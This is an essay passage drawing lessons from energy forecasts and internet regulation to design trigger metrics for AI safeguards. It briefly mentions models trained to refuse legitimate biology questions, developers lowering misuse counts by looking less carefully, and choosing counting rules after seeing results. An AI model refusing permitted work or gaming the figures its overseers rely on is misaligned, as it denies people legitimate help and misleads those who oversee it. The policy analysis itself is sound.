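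## Checking an indicator's forecasting record: lessons from energy

A rule meant to trigger early action depends on a forecast as well as a sound indicator. A developer that sets a threshold to leave six months of lead time is predicting how fast its models will improve in those months. A trial like those used for drugs cannot show whether that prediction is accurate, but past forecasts can be compared with what happened. Energy has an unusually good record for this comparison because planners have published long-range forecasts for more than fifty years, and solar panels and power stations are easy to count.

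### Solar power: forecasters who expected too little

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental advisory body, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The baseline scenario in the 2018 edition projected that yearly solar installations would fall steadily to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). One gigawatt is about the capacity of a large nuclear reactor. In 2025, the IEA expected the world to install nearly 600 GW that year, more than six times the level it had projected for 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

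In effect, the IEA used the latest year's solar installations as its indicator of future installations. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency repeatedly projected that annual installations would stay at about their current level. When they grew instead, it raised the starting point to match the new data and projected flat installations again.

If a forecaster's errors are due to chance, the forecasts should be too high about as often as too low, and ten misses in a row on the same side would happen about once in 500 tries. Successive forecasts share assumptions, so such a run is more likely than that, but a long run of errors in one direction still suggests a faulty method. AI developers can check their own capability forecasts for such runs. When a forecast is used to trigger safeguards, predicting too little change is the more dangerous mistake, because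 the danger then arrives before the safeguards are ready.

The IEA's baseline describes what would happen under a given set of policies, and governments later adopted stronger ones. That could explain a few misses, but a forecaster who sees policy strengthen year after year can start to allow for it. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie also underestimated solar. In 2019 it projected that installations would peak at 120–125 GW a year through 2024, and the industry passed that level within about two years, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

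A study of every edition of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine describes, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but projections of solar were far too low. A good record of forecasting one quantity is therefore weak evidence that forecasts of another will be accurate, even when the same people use the same models. Energy demand changes slowly, so a forecaster who assumes that next year will resemble this one will usually be about right, but the same assumption leads to large errors for anything that grows exponentially.

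Forecasts of solar's cost had the same fault. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and never reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual fall leaves 77% of the original cost, while a 15% annual fall leaves 20%.

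Part of the explanation is that modellers had added limits by hand. Many set a floor below which the cost of solar could never fall, and actual costs then fell below one floor after another. Others capped how fast the world could build solar. Without limits, the models could produce implausibly fast growth, but Way and colleagues found no empirical evidence for the floors. Every such limit also pushed the forecasts toward slower progress. Someone forecasting AI who flattens a trend because its continuation looks absurd should have some evidence for where it will flatten.

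### Forecasting from long cost series

Way and colleagues forecast costs with *Wright's law*, under which the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. In symbols,

C = C₀(X/X₀)^(−b),

where C₀ is the cost at some starting date, X₀ is the total number of units that manufacturers had made by then, C and X are the same quantities later, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. When production doubles, X/X₀ is 2 and the cost falls to 2^(−b) of what it was. The percentage fall, 1 − 2^(−b), is the *learning rate*. A learning rate of 20% means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, production has grown 1,024-fold and the cost is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 of the original, or about 11%.

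The main alternative to Wright's law is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of how much is produced. The two laws give the same forecast while production grows at a steady exponential rate, but different forecasts when growth slows. The table shows how fast costs would fall under Wright's law with a 20% learning rate.

| Yearly growth in cumulative production | Years per doubling | Yearly fall in cost |
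|---|---|---|
| 44% | 1.9 | 11% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6% |
| 10% | 7.3 | 3% |

Energy from solar grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years, but it cannot keep growing that fast for much longer. At their current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026). When growth slows, someone who had fitted Moore's law to past data would still forecast rapid falls in cost, while someone who had fitted Wright's law would forecast slower ones.

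Researchers *backtest* these methods by choosing a past date, making a forecast using only the data available then, and comparing it with what happened. Way and colleagues relied on earlier backtests that covered 50 technologies and about 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method's error ranges implied. This is more useful to a planner than a single accurate forecast because it shows how much to trust the next one. However, the forecasts overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 6,000 independent tests.

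Wright's law gives the cost at a given level of production but does not forecast how much anyone will build. When Way and colleagues backtested it on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, they supplied the production figures from later years, which a real forecaster would not have had. This probably didn't inflate the method's measured accuracy much. Way and colleagues report that Moore's law, which needs only past costs, is about as accurate, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods' errors are highly correlated. A Wright's-law forecast published in 2010 came far closer to the 2020 cost of solar than any official or academic projection of the time.

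A more serious limit is that the method suits technologies that are already improving. Way and colleagues point out that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. A forecaster has to decide early on whether a new technology will get cheaper, as solar panels did, or stay about as expensive, as carbon capture has, and fitting a curve to the technologies that got cheaper doesn't help with that decision.

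A good forecasting record also doesn't show that Wright's law can guide policy. If building solar panels makes them cheaper, governments can lower the cost by subsidising them. If costs fall over time regardless of production, subsidies add panels without lowering their cost. Because solar production grew exponentially for decades, both explanations fit the record about equally well. Cumulative production may predict cost well and still be an unproven surrogate for it, much as extra heartbeats predicted deaths but were not a safe target for drugs.

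### Nuclear power: orders that followed the forecast

US utilities ordered reactors in large numbers in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and official forecasters expected nuclear power to grow to match. Utilities later canceled many of the orders, and the country built far less nuclear capacity than forecast. Orders are weaker evidence of future capacity than they seem, because a company can cancel a signed contract if demand weakens or costs rise, and both happened. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Grubler (2009) estimates that construction costs in Germany and especially the US rose 10–15% a year after inflation. Ten years at that rate would multiply a reactor's cost by between 2.6 and 4.

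In France, by comparison, the government backed the reactor orders and the reactors were built. In 1973 the commission that planned the programme predicted that the country would use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985 and 750 in 2000. Actual use was 300 and 430, so the forecast was 33% too high after 12 years and 74% too high after 27. The state utility had first imagined 80 reactors of the standard type and 20 of a more advanced kind. France finished 58 of the standard type and still ended up with more capacity than it needed.

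French reactor orders predicted how many reactors would be built, but not how many would be needed. The utility kept ordering five or six a year even as the oil shocks slowed the growth in demand, because its forecasts did not yet reflect the slowdown. Since the orders were based on the demand forecast, they were not independent evidence for it. Spending on AI data centres has the same weakness as evidence about future AI. Companies order chips because they expect more capable models and more customers, so the orders mostly reflect that expectation.

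Reactors also became more expensive to build. Grubler found that construction cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first and last generations (journal version: *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, 2010). Average construction time doubled, from 63 months to 126. The planners had expected larger reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt, but their added complexity and longer construction times more than cancelled the savings.

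An analyst who applied a 20% learning rate to the French programme after the first six reactors would have expected costs to fall by about half by the 58th, after about 3.3 doublings. That forecast would have been wrong by a factor of more than six. The analyst could have avoided this error by estimating the rate from French costs instead of taking it from elsewhere, since cost per kilowatt had already risen by about 50% between 1974 and 1984. French planners knew costs were rising but were not alarmed, because other countries were doing worse.

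Studies disagree about how much costs rose. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* uses figures that France's national audit office published in 2012 and concludes that earlier studies overstated the increase. It also finds that costs fell with experience when builders repeated a reactor of the same size and type. In both accounts, the later, larger reactors cost more. Together, they suggest that builders learn when they repeat a design and lose much of the benefit when they change it, so a cost series that mixes several designs may be a poor predictor of what the next design will cost.

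### Green hydrogen: turning announcements into expected completions

Producers make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity in a machine called an electrolyser. Governments hope to use it for steel, shipping and other industries that are hard to run directly on electricity. Because the industry is new, people often judge its progress by adding up the projects that companies have announced.

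Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025), in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, tracked 190 projects that companies had scheduled to open in 2023. In 2021, these projects totaled 4.3 GW of new capacity. The total scheduled for 2023 fell to 2.6 GW in 2022 and to 1 GW in 2023. Companies finished 0.3 GW on time, or 7% of the 2021 figure. For projects scheduled to open in 2022, the equivalent share was 6%.

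The 7% figure overstates how much the companies that made the early announcements delivered on time. Almost none of the projects on the 2021 list opened on time. About 86% of their capacity was late and 14% was no longer in the database, so nearly all of the 0.3 GW came from projects that joined the 2023 list later. If one instead counts all the capacity in operation by 2023, including plants that opened earlier, companies delivered 0.92 GW of a promised 7.1 GW, or 13%.

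A planner can correct for this by multiplying each group of announcements by the share of similar announcements that companies completed on time in the past:

expected completions = (capacity at stage 1 × past rate for stage 1) + (capacity at stage 2 × past rate for stage 2) + …

At the end of 2023, companies had announced about 12 GW of capacity for 2024 and had made a final investment decision or begun construction on about 5 GW of it. Of the projects due to open in 2023, companies finished on time 8% of those that were at that stage in 2022 and none of those at earlier stages.

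| Stage | Announced for 2024 | Past on-time rate | Expected on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment decided or construction begun | 5 GW | 8% | 0.4 GW |
| Concept or feasibility study | 7 GW | 0% | 0 GW |
| Total | 12 GW | | 0.4 GW |

This estimates how much of the announced capacity would open on time. To estimate the total that would open, the planner should also allow for projects not yet listed for 2024. The 0.3 GW that opened in 2023 was about 12% of the 2.6 GW listed a year earlier, and the same share of 12 GW would be 1.4 GW. On either estimate, the planner should expect only a small fraction of the 12 GW.

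These rates come from 2022 and 2023, which were bad years. Odenweller and Ueckerdt mention pandemic supply problems, the European energy crisis and rising interest rates, and say it is too early to tell whether those years were exceptions. A sensible planner would therefore also test higher completion rates. If companies finished half of the 5 GW on time, about six times the past rate, the result would still be only 2.5 GW. Many late projects may also open eventually, so a completion rate is hard to interpret unless it specifies a date.

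Meanwhile, the capacity that companies had announced for 2030 grew from 161 GW to 422 GW in three years. The new total was more than most scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C require, but about 97% of it was still at the concept or feasibility stage. Someone watching only announcements would have concluded that the industry was catching up with its targets while it was missing nearly all of its deadlines.

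Long cost series appear to have been better guides than announcements and orders, although they forecast different things. A cost series records what manufacturers have already achieved, whereas an announcement records what a company hopes to do, is easy to make and may attract subsidies or investors. An investment decision commits more money, which is probably why it was more informative, though at 8% not by much.

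AI companies also announce measures they have not yet taken, such as stronger security and new safeguards. A regulator whose plan depends on a promised safeguard should check how many earlier promises the company kept on time, and shouldn't assume that hydrogen's 7% applies. Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that researchers have found similar failure rates for complex, customised projects such as carbon capture plants, but not for solar and wind, whose builders install many copies of a standard product.

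### Replacing coal with gas: an indicator that left out the leaks

A power station that burns natural gas emits about half as much carbon dioxide as one that burns coal. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Gas Bridge Revisited* credits the switch from coal to gas with about two-thirds of the fall in carbon dioxide from US power stations between 2005 and 2019. Anyone who used those emissions as an indicator would have expected a large benefit for the climate. But the indicator leaves out the natural gas that escapes before anyone burns it. That gas is mostly methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide.

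Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* that the supply chain emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015. That equals 2.3% of US gas production and is about 60% more than the official estimate by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They scaled up existing measurements, made at or just downwind of whole facilities, to a national total and checked the results against aircraft measurements over nine producing regions.

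Over 20 years, leaks on that scale cause about as much warming as the carbon dioxide from burning the gas. Over 100 years, they cause 31% as much, because methane does not stay in the air for long. Suppose a coal plant's carbon dioxide causes 100 units of warming, and the carbon dioxide from the gas plant that replaces it causes 50. With leaks included, the gas plant's total is about 100 units over 20 years, which eliminates the benefit of switching, or about 66 over 100 years, which leaves about two-thirds of it.

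This simple calculation makes gas look slightly worse than it is, because it ignores the methane that escapes from coal mines and the higher efficiency of modern gas plants. Resources for the Future's *Understanding a new study on oil and gas methane emissions* puts the break-even point at about 4% leakage over 20 years and 8% over 100, and concludes that switching from coal to gas helped over any period. According to *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026), other estimates of the break-even point range from 0.2% to 10%, partly because they use different time horizons. At 2.3% leakage, the switch probably helped, but by much less in the first two decades than the carbon dioxide figures implied.

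The critics use higher leak rates. Gas Outlook's *Two-thirds of U.S. GHG cuts since 2005 wiped out by higher methane* cites a 2022 estimate of 4.8% that includes leaks closer to the customer. Under the thresholds from Resources for the Future, that leak rate would make gas worse than coal over 20 years but still better over 100. The article also reports a calculation by Kevin Kircher, an engineer at Purdue University, that US greenhouse gas emissions may have fallen by about 5% since 2005, rather than the official 17%.

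Carbon dioxide figures leave out methane, and the official greenhouse gas total includes too little of it. US gas production grew sharply after 2005, so the undercount in the official total probably grew too, while people were using the figures to judge progress. A constant undercount would have done less harm, because it would have left the change since 2005 roughly right.

The EPA assigned a standard leak rate to each type of equipment and multiplied it by the amount of equipment in use. Alvarez and colleagues think this missed malfunctions, which cause a large share of the leaks. In an infrared survey of about 8,000 production sites, only about 4% had a large visible plume. Researchers also need permission to measure on site, and the operators who agree may run cleaner sites or fix problems before the visit. Fixing problems beforehand would be a milder version of what Volkswagen did when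 it programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. The EPA later revised its 2015 estimate down, which widened the gap to 70%, according to *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites*.

Better measurements would not solve every problem. Many wells produce both oil and gas, but *Methane by the Numbers* (Johnson, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) shows that three of six common measures of methane intensity attribute all of the methane to the gas. This can make an oil-rich region look worse than a gas-rich one for no good reason.

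An AI developer can repeat both mistakes. The rate at which its chatbot refuses dangerous requests doesn't cover what people do with stolen copies of the model. A safeguard's average performance over thousands of ordinary requests may barely reflect the few failures that would do most of the damage.

### Technologies with a short record

Solar forecasters have decades of cost data, while people who forecast AI capabilities usually have a few years of scores, often on tests that have since become too easy. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) derives error ranges for a simple cost forecast and tests them on real technologies. The same reasoning shows how much a short record makes a forecast less reliable.

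Suppose the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a steady trend plus random noise with standard deviation K. Over h future years, the noise adds hK² to the variance of the forecast. The forecaster must also estimate the trend from n past yearly changes, and any error in the trend repeats every year, which adds h²K²/n. The typical error is therefore

K × √(h + h²/n).

If K = 0.1, or about 10% a year, and the record contains 40 past changes, about 95% of outcomes ten years ahead should fall within a factor of 2 of the forecast. With only five past changes, the factor is 3, or somewhat more in practice, because five numbers are too few to estimate K well. For a forecast one year ahead, the two records give nearly the same error. A forecaster with a short record should therefore forecast a short way ahead and update often.

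Way and colleagues had only a short, erratic series of electrolyser costs, and their backtested forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate than those for solar, wind and batteries. But the error ranges were wide enough to include the actual costs. A short record can still support a sound forecast, provided that people using the forecast plan for the whole range and not just the middle.

The formula assumes that the trend stays the same, which past data cannot guarantee. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any formula for a technology's costs is likely to fail when the technology itself changes substantially. AI developers change their training methods often, and the recent acceleration in pretraining loss is a reason to doubt that even the longest AI trends are stable. This supports giving a trigger a wider buffer than the formula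 alone would give.

Short records make completion rates unreliable as well. If an AI company has promised five security upgrades and finished two on time, its rate is 40%, but that record is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The regulator could enlarge the sample by adding promises from similar companies, at the risk of including some that are not similar enough. Until it has a better estimate, it should not make plans that depend on the sixth upgrade arriving on time.

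AI forecasters can build a track record faster than energy planners could. A French reactor took five to ten years to build, whereas AI companies release new models every few months, so a forecaster who writes down a predicted score for each release can have a record within a year or two. But that record would cover only the scores, not the harm they are meant to predict.

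## Deciding what to count and who reports it: lessons from internet regulation

A trigger metric also needs a definition. Deaths and gigawatts are fairly easy to count, but internet regulators have had to measure competition, access, illegal speech and privacy, often with figures from the companies they regulate. Their results have depended heavily on what counted as one unit, who did the counting and when the counting stopped.

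### Telephone competition: every number was rising

Until the 1990s, most Americans could get local telephone service from only one company. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required these incumbents, chiefly the regional "Baby Bells", to lease parts of their networks to new rivals. Congress hoped competition would lower prices and improve service.

Four years later the rivals seemed to be thriving. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, reported in *Telecommunications @ the Millennium* (2000) that the rivals had won 4% of local lines and accounted for 65% of the business lines added in one recent quarter. The Competitive Broadband Coalition's *Four Years After Passage of the Telecommunications Reform Act of 1996* (2000) counts 333 rivals, up from 13 before the Act, and gives a combined market value of $86.4 billion for 35 of them. In the same press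 release, a former congressman who had worked on the Act called the industry's growth "evidence that Congress got it right".

The FCC singled out two entrants, WinStar and Teligent, that were already serving businesses by radio in most of the largest markets. WinStar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 and Teligent in May. *Is Structural Separation of Incumbent Local Exchange Carriers Necessary for Competition?* (Crandall and Sidak, 2001) lists both companies among at least twenty notable failures between May 2000 and September 2001. The table combines their rivals' figures with later ones from the FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2007), the Congressional Research Service's *Local Telephone Competition* and Light Reading (2003).

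| Measure of the new entrants | Around the start of 2000 | Around the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines they served | 8.2 million | 24.9 million |
| Lines that reached customers over their own wires | 2.7 million | 6.5 million |
| Companies in business | about 300 | 80–100 (May 2003) |
| Market value of publicly traded entrants | $86.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

The number of lines served by new telephone companies tripled even as most of those companies disappeared, so a count of lines would have suggested that competition was growing. About 77% of the added lines ran over other companies' wires. At the end of 2002, the entrants served 13% of all lines but owned the last stretch of wire to the customer for only about 3%. *The Telecommunications Crash* (Litan 2002) puts the Bell companies' share of lines at about 95%, probably because it includes lines that they leased to rivals.

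The right count depends on the outcome Congress wanted. A household that switched to a cheaper company using leased wires had a real choice. But if Congress wanted rivals that could survive without the incumbents, 3% was the better figure. Competition over leased lines also proved fragile. Entrants were leasing 17.1 million lines with the incumbents' switching equipment in mid-2004, and half as many two years later.

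Even the number of companies was uncertain. The coalition counted 13 entrants before the Act, while the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 106-1069* gives 94 for 1996 and 355 for 1998. Depending on the count used, the number of entrants had grown about 26-fold or less than fourfold. The FCC's line count for the end of 1999 covered just 81 companies, because only those with at least 10,000 lines in a state had to report.

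When the FCC extended that reporting duty to smaller companies in 2005, the change made the decline in entrants' lines look smaller. Entrants' lines appear to have fallen by 1.5 million between December 2004 and December 2005. Excluding the small companies, they fell by about 3.6 million. Part of that larger fall reflects mergers, because when an entrant merged with the local incumbent, the FCC began counting the entrant's lines as the incumbent's.

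The capital that entrants raised was an even weaker sign of lasting competition. It reflected investors' expectations, much as French reactor orders reflected those of planners. Entrants spent more than $60 billion between 1996 and 2001. In 2000, local carriers' capital spending rose by 39%, while revenue from the networks it paid for reportedly rose by only 11%.

People still disagree about who was to blame. The Bells argued that the FCC had made leasing too cheap and so attracted too many entrants. Entrants and consumer groups blamed the Bells' lawsuits, which kept the leasing rules in doubt until the Supreme Court upheld them in 2002. Crandall and Sidak, in an article commissioned by the incumbents' trade association, mainly blame entrants for building too far ahead of demand.

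The Act's defenders can argue that it helped customers. Litan found that the price of every major telecommunications service except cable television had fallen after inflation since 1996, although he gives much of the credit to wireless licences that the FCC had decided to issue a year before the Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *They Came Not to Bury, But to Praise the Telecom Act* (2026), most of the policy veterans at a 2026 discussion thought the law had succeeded in spurring competition and new technology. So the early figures were a better guide to whether customers would benefit than to whether the entrants would last.

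*Telecommunications*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, gave a more cautious reading at the time. It concluded that little competition had emerged, because incumbents still held about 97% of the market at the end of 1998.

### Broadband maps: one connected home in a block

To estimate how many Americans could get broadband, the FCC for years used a form on which internet providers listed the census blocks they served. Techdirt's *Microsoft Data Shows That The FCC's Broadband Maps Are Fantasy* (2021) points out that a block may be one city block but can cover hundreds of square miles in rural areas. A provider could list a whole block if it served one customer there. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Rips FCC For Misleading And Inaccurate US Broadband Coverage Maps*, it could also list a block it did not serve but could have served "without an extraordinary commitment of resources".

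Suppose a county has ten blocks of 100 homes each, and providers reach every home in nine blocks but only one home in the tenth. The FCC's method would count the tenth block as fully served and put coverage at 100%, but 99 homes have no service and the true figure is 90.1%. Honest reporting could overstate a provider's coverage but could hardly understate it, so errors in different places did not cancel out.

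The FCC concluded that about 92% of the country could get broadband, according to Next TV's *Microsoft*. That would leave roughly 26 million people without access. Microsoft estimated from its own anonymised data that 162.8 million people, about half the population, were not using the internet at broadband speed, Digital Trends reported.

The FCC counted people who could buy broadband and Microsoft counted people who used it, so their figures conflict less than they seem to. PC Gamer's *Microsoft says FCC’s broadband report ‘overstates’ high-speed availability* notes that usage also depends on quality and cost. In 2002, Litan reported that more than 90% of households could buy broadband but only about 8% had it.

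Microsoft's better argument was that usage, especially in rural areas, had not kept up with the growth in access shown in the FCC's draft report. High prices can explain a steady gap between access and usage, but they don't as easily explain why new access would bring so few new users.

Some of the growth in the draft was an error, because BarrierFree, a small provider, had grossly overstated its coverage in its first filing. Free Press, an advocacy group, noticed the mistake and the company admitted it, according to Community Networks' *FCC Making Improvements to Data Collection But Not There Yet*. In the FCC's defence, it had published the draft, which let outsiders find the error before the report was final. The old method was also cheap, covered the whole country, and worked reasonably well in cities, where blocks are small.

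Congress ordered a replacement map in 2020, and the FCC published the first version in November 2022. The new map lists individual homes and businesses, and residents, local governments and others can challenge entries they think are wrong. A provider can still claim a home it has not connected, but only if it could connect it within ten business days of a request, a deadline that somebody can test.

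However, providers still supply the claims behind the FCC's broadband maps, and BroadbandNow's *Lawmakers Complain FCC’s New Broadband Maps Are Still Inaccurate Post-Form 477* reports that lawmakers still find the maps inaccurate. BroadbandNow, which runs a commercial website about internet service, estimates in *Broadband Overstated in Every State* that providers over-report cable by 14% and fixed wireless by 58%. If these estimates are even roughly right, taking the same percentage off every claim would not correct the map.

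### Fixing the unit

Anyone who sets a trigger metric should write down how it will be counted before seeing any results. Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Mythos scores three times as high if the rule counts successful attempts, but the two models tie if it records only whether a model has ever completed the attack. A developer that could choose the rule after seeing the results could defend whichever one suited it. Reports of misuse raise the same problem, since a thousand dangerous requests from one user could count as one incident or a thousand.

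Reporting data in finer units takes more work. The instructions for the old broadband form ran to 39 pages, a heavier burden for small providers than for large ones. Finer units also don't correct false entries. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, told the FCC to put accuracy ahead of detail. If the FCC wanted more detail, NTIA recommended seeking it only in the small share of census blocks large enough to hide real variation.

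AI developers can save effort in the same way. A rough count is enough for a model that falls far below the threshold on any reasonable definition, and a careful count can wait until a model gets close. A unit may also stop making sense as the technology changes. If a regulator has to replace it, publishing both the old and new counts for a year or so would keep people from mistaking a change of definition for a trend.

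### NetzDG: complaints that depended on the form

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, took full effect at the start of 2018. It required social networks to deal quickly with complaints about hate speech and other criminal content (CMS Law-Now, *Facebook fined EUR 2 m for infringement of Germany's Network Enforcement Act*, 2019). Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

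For the first half of 2018, Facebook disclosed 1,704 pieces of allegedly illegal content, according to the magazine CFO. YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. The gap is a poor measure of how much illegal content each site carried. YouTube and Twitter had added a NetzDG option to the menu that people already used to flag posts, while Facebook had put its NetzDG form on a separate page. Facebook therefore had two channels for complaints, and it reported only those that came through the NetzDG form, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019).

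In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million, saying that the incomplete count gave the public a "distorted picture". Facebook replied that it had complied and that parts of the law "lacked clarity", Business Recorder reported. Whoever was right, readers could not use the reports to compare the platforms.

A complete count would still have been hard to interpret. Complaints can rise because there is more illegal content or because more people have learned how to report it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, required companies to report data breaches to regulators, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) cites a report from that July that UK notifications had quadrupled. Much of that increase probably came from the new reporting requirement, since breaches themselves are unlikely to have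 quadrupled in two months.

The reporting threshold also gave small networks an incentive to make the complaint form hard to find, since this could keep them under 100 complaints. Similarly, an AI developer that reports how many misuse attempts it detected can lower the number by looking less carefully.

NetzDG's defenders can fairly answer that the law was mainly meant to get complaints handled quickly, and that a bad count doesn't show it failed. The reports also gave officials something to check, and in August 2019 the Federal Office of Justice opened 31 proceedings against social networks, partly because of what the networks had published.

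### Choosing who supplies the number

Where possible, a regulator should use numbers that the regulated company does not produce. For example, France's data protection regulator loads the country's 1,000 most popular websites itself and records which outside companies each one contacts, so it doesn't have to ask the websites. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) describes these checks and uses a similar method.

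Outsiders may have interests of their own. Microsoft's broadband estimate was useful because the company's incentives differed from the providers', but Microsoft wasn't neutral, because it sells online services and benefits when more people have fast connections.

Independent measurement also takes staff and access. Of 30 European data protection authorities, 21 told the EU's central privacy body that they lacked the people, money or technology they needed. An outsider who scans a website can see which companies the site contacts but not what those companies do with the data. Similarly, someone testing a finished AI model can't see whether the test questions were in its training data. Evaluators who work inside an AI company may be able to find out, but only if the company shows them the relevant records.

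A regulator can relax this rule if it can check a random sample of the company's claims. If 5% of the claims are false, a sample of 60 will include at least one false claim about 95% of the time, because 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05. An auditor could, for example, regrade 60 transcripts from a developer's safety tests. But the auditor has to choose the sample, and the penalty has to be large enough to matter to the company. A €2 million fine would have equaled about 20 minutes of Facebook's revenue in 2018, while fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

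A company's own number also deserves more trust when it goes against the company's interests. If a developer reports that its model has crossed a threshold that will delay the launch, the model probably has crossed it. The report is weaker evidence if the company also advertises how powerful its models are.

### Trackers after the GDPR: the first week and the next six months

When someone opens a web page, the browser usually also contacts outside companies, or vendors, that supply advertisements, videos or visitor statistics. Many vendors use identifiers to recognise the same person again. The GDPR requires companies to limit the personal data they process, so one natural measure of its effect is the number of vendors each website contacts.

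Johnson and colleagues took the 2,000 most popular websites in each EU country, the US, Canada and the world, about 28,000 sites after removing duplicates. Their software opened each homepage through a connection that made the visitor appear to be in France, and recorded every outside domain the browser contacted. It never clicked on a consent notice. They then used a database to match the domains to the companies that owned them, because one company may use several domains. They ran one scan in the two days before enforcement began on 25 May 2018 and thirteen more by early December. They got results from 27,303 sites.

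They also measured *concentration*, how much a few companies dominate a market, with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. Ten companies with equal shares give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and five give 5 × 20² = 2,000.

| Average or index | Just before | One week after | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
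| Advertising vendors per site | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Websites cut their vendors by about 15% in the first week, and three quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline. They mostly kept the largest vendors. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival dropped one of the two, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. But concentration fell by 6% among vendors not owned by Google or Facebook. By December, the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to their original levels, though the advertising figures had not fully done so.

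The study had no control group, because websites outside Europe must also follow the GDPR if they target Europeans, and some sites may have changed how they treated everyone. It could therefore only compare websites before and after the law took effect. That works well over one week, when little else is likely to have changed, but less well over six months. The average number of vendors had been growing by about 6% a year, so without the law it might have reached 15 by December. The observed 14.6 may therefore reflect a lasting reduction of about 3%.

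Weak enforcement may explain part of the rebound. Regulators criticised the industry but didn't fine any company in it until the end of 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Websites that had cut vendors in May 2018 had time to notice that those that hadn't were not being fined.

Other studies also found little lasting change. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that the average Android app in the UK contained trackers from about as many companies as before. *Privacy Rarely Considered* (2022) cites three studies that found little change in tracking on websites. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) still cites the first-week rise of 17% in concentration to argue that smaller firms are increasingly at a disadvantage, although across all vendors the rise had disappeared by the end of 2018.

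The number of vendors a website contacts is only a partial measure of privacy. *The European Union general data protection regulation* credits the law with making companies audit the data they collect and closely examine how reliable their vendors are. A website could do both, share far less about each visitor and still contact 14 vendors. The GDPR also gave people rights to see, correct and erase their data, which a count of trackers doesn't measure.

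### Deciding how long to watch, and for what else

After one week, the GDPR had cut tracking by 15% and strengthened Google, but six months later both effects had shrunk to a fraction of their original size. The observation period should therefore be longer than the first reaction, and regulators can set it by asking what could undo the change. Websites needed time to learn how strictly regulators would enforce the law. New telephone companies looked healthy until they had to earn back what they had spent. For an AI safeguard, the period should at least cover the time attackers need to find and share a way around it.

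A longer measurement period delays the result and makes it harder to say what caused a change, which is why Johnson and colleagues trust their one-week estimates most. Starting earlier makes the cause easier to identify. With a year of scans from before the deadline, they could have measured the existing growth themselves and estimated how many vendors sites would have used without the law.

If a test suggests that a model has become dangerous, the developer should make an exception to the rule by adding safeguards at once and investigating afterwards. The long observation period is for concluding that a safeguard works or is safe to remove. It can also be shorter if the developer can quickly reverse the decision, for example by restoring the safeguard for every user on the same day.

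Regulators should also name the side effects they will measure before the rule takes effect. Johnson and colleagues could show that websites had favoured the largest vendors only because they measured market shares as well as the number of vendors. A strict trigger for AI models might lead developers to train models to refuse legitimate questions from biologists, or impose testing costs that only the largest developers can afford. Regulators could measure the first effect as the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmless questions, and the second with the same concentration index.

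Each extra measure costs money and adds a chance of a false alarm. If a regulator tracks twenty unrelated side effects and each has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, the chance that at least one will is 64%. It is better to pick three or four likely side effects and say in advance how large a change would prompt a review. A small trial the developer can easily reverse may need only one or two measures, but a rule that covers the whole industry should have all three or four, with baselines measured before it starts.

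## Comparing candidate AI metrics: compute, training loss and capability tests

Most proposed trigger metrics for AI measure the computing power used to train a model, how well it predicts text, or what it can do. A developer can estimate computing power before training begins and measure the model's predictions during the first stage of training, but can test its abilities properly only once the model is finished. The two early measurements leave the most lead time, but they are also the furthest removed from any harm, and by the end of 2026 both had visibly diverged from what models could do.

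### Training compute and the lines in law

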